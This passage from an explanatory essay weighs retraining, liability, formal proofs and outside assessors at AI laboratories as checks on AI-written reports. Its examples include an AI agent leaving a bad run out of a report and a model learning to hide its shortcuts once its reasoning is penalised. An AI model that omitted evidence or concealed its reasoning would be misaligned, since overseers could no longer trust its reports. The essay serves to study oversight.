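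The big advantage of retraining a model is that the developer can correct a fault in every future copy, whereas dismissing an auditor changes one career and perhaps frightens some colleagues. The developer can then test the correction on a thousand invented reports, each with a bad run somewhere in the register.

Training can only correct faults that graders detect. If graders open the links but don't count the runs, they will reward an agent for leaving out a bad run. In Google's small training run, a penalty on a model's reasoning mostly taught it to stop mentioning shortcuts. Companies that buy access to an agent usually can't retrain it themselves, so they have to hope the developer agrees that a fault matters.

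Liability looks more promising for reports that outsiders rely on, while retraining looks more promising for common faults that graders can detect without asking the model. Even together, they may not replace a professional's fear of disgrace, so AI-written reports probably need more checking than human-written ones.

### Claims that software can prove

Deterrence hardly matters for a claim that software can check completely. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the writer states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. The reader doesn't have to trust the writer, whether the writer is a person or an AI system.

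Completeness also matters much less for formal proofs, because omitted evidence can't make a valid proof invalid. The reader still has to check that the formal theorem means the same as the English sentence. For example, an agent might write that a program never loses a temperature reading, when its proof assumes that the disk never fails.

Most technical reports contain few claims that software can prove. It could prove that the agent's five figures average exactly 2.50, but it couldn't prove from those figures that there was no sixth run, or that the new method will forecast next winter better than the old one.

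### AI-drafted work in the two professions

SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports that scepticism about generative AI had led managers at intelligence agencies to ban it, severely limit it or confine it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. By April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, had disclosed that one of the agency's more than 300 AI projects in 2025 produced an intelligence report entirely by machine, according to Ujasusi Blog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026).

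Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive on the agencies' use of AI, staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI. They must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. ODNI also wants agencies to be able to trace AI outputs to their inputs as far as practicable, and to design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206.

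These rules are sensible, but an official couldn't tell from a watermark on a report about Tolm whether AI had translated the port's schedule or written the forecast about submarines. The directive also mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

Writers in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, disagree about how quickly to adopt AI. *AI and Expertise*, published in September 2026 by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and "sense-making" to an agency. On this view, an analyst who relies on AI delegates part of that work again, and the decision-maker depends on both the analyst and the AI.

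Edmondson warned in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain. He thinks the harm rarely appears as an immediate error. If so, checking the endnotes would probably miss it. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, saw more danger in delay, and argued in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

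*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the journal's June issue, adds that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. These are arguments from professionals rather than measurements. The agencies also don't seem to have settled basic questions such as how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, which The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* still lists as open. It notes that an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait days for someone to validate the sourcing.

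Audit regulators have focused mainly on how auditors document their use of AI. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on using and documenting AI tools in audits. It also reviewed how six large firms approve automated tools, and found that the firms did little formal monitoring of whether the tools improved audit quality.

The rules on audit files already suggest what a firm should record. Suppose an AI tool compares 3,000 of Corrie's invoices with its ledger and puts a tick mark beside each. For an experienced outsider to understand the work, R.O. would need to record which version of the tool she used, what it compared and how she dealt with the mismatches. An AI tool could also produce ghost ticks by the thousand. But a reviewer with the invoices and the ledger could use different software to repeat the entire comparison, which nobody would have time to do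 by hand.

### Outside assessors at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections, but two of them have begun to let outsiders examine internal evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR access much like an employee's, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

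The METR team has six people, with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

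METR said Anthropic's redactions to that study could cover any non-public information. A committee of British MPs asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. According to White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chairman replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial secrecy might justify withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

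OpenAI named four assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will examine specific claims, such as the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out this approach of testing developers' safety claims, which borrows from independent auditing in other industries. The approach resembles GAO's method, except that Apollo can look for evidence beyond what the developer cites.

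The terms bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

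Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff have six weeks. OpenAI approves who takes part and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

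The harshest criticism came before either arrangement was announced. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. He pointed to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, its roughly 35 employees, and the valuable free use of AI models it accepts from the companies it assesses. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also discloses the free access, which helps readers judge the problem but doesn't remove it.

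His point about authority is the hardest to answer. An audit firm can't turn away the PCAOB's inspectors, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it. The right to publish gives METR some protection, since it could tell the public if that happened.

Who sets the scope also affects how much an assessor can find. At the weather company, an assessor with the full register of runs could discover the missing result in minutes, but one who could see only the logs the agent cited would find five good runs, five sound links and no sign of the missing result.
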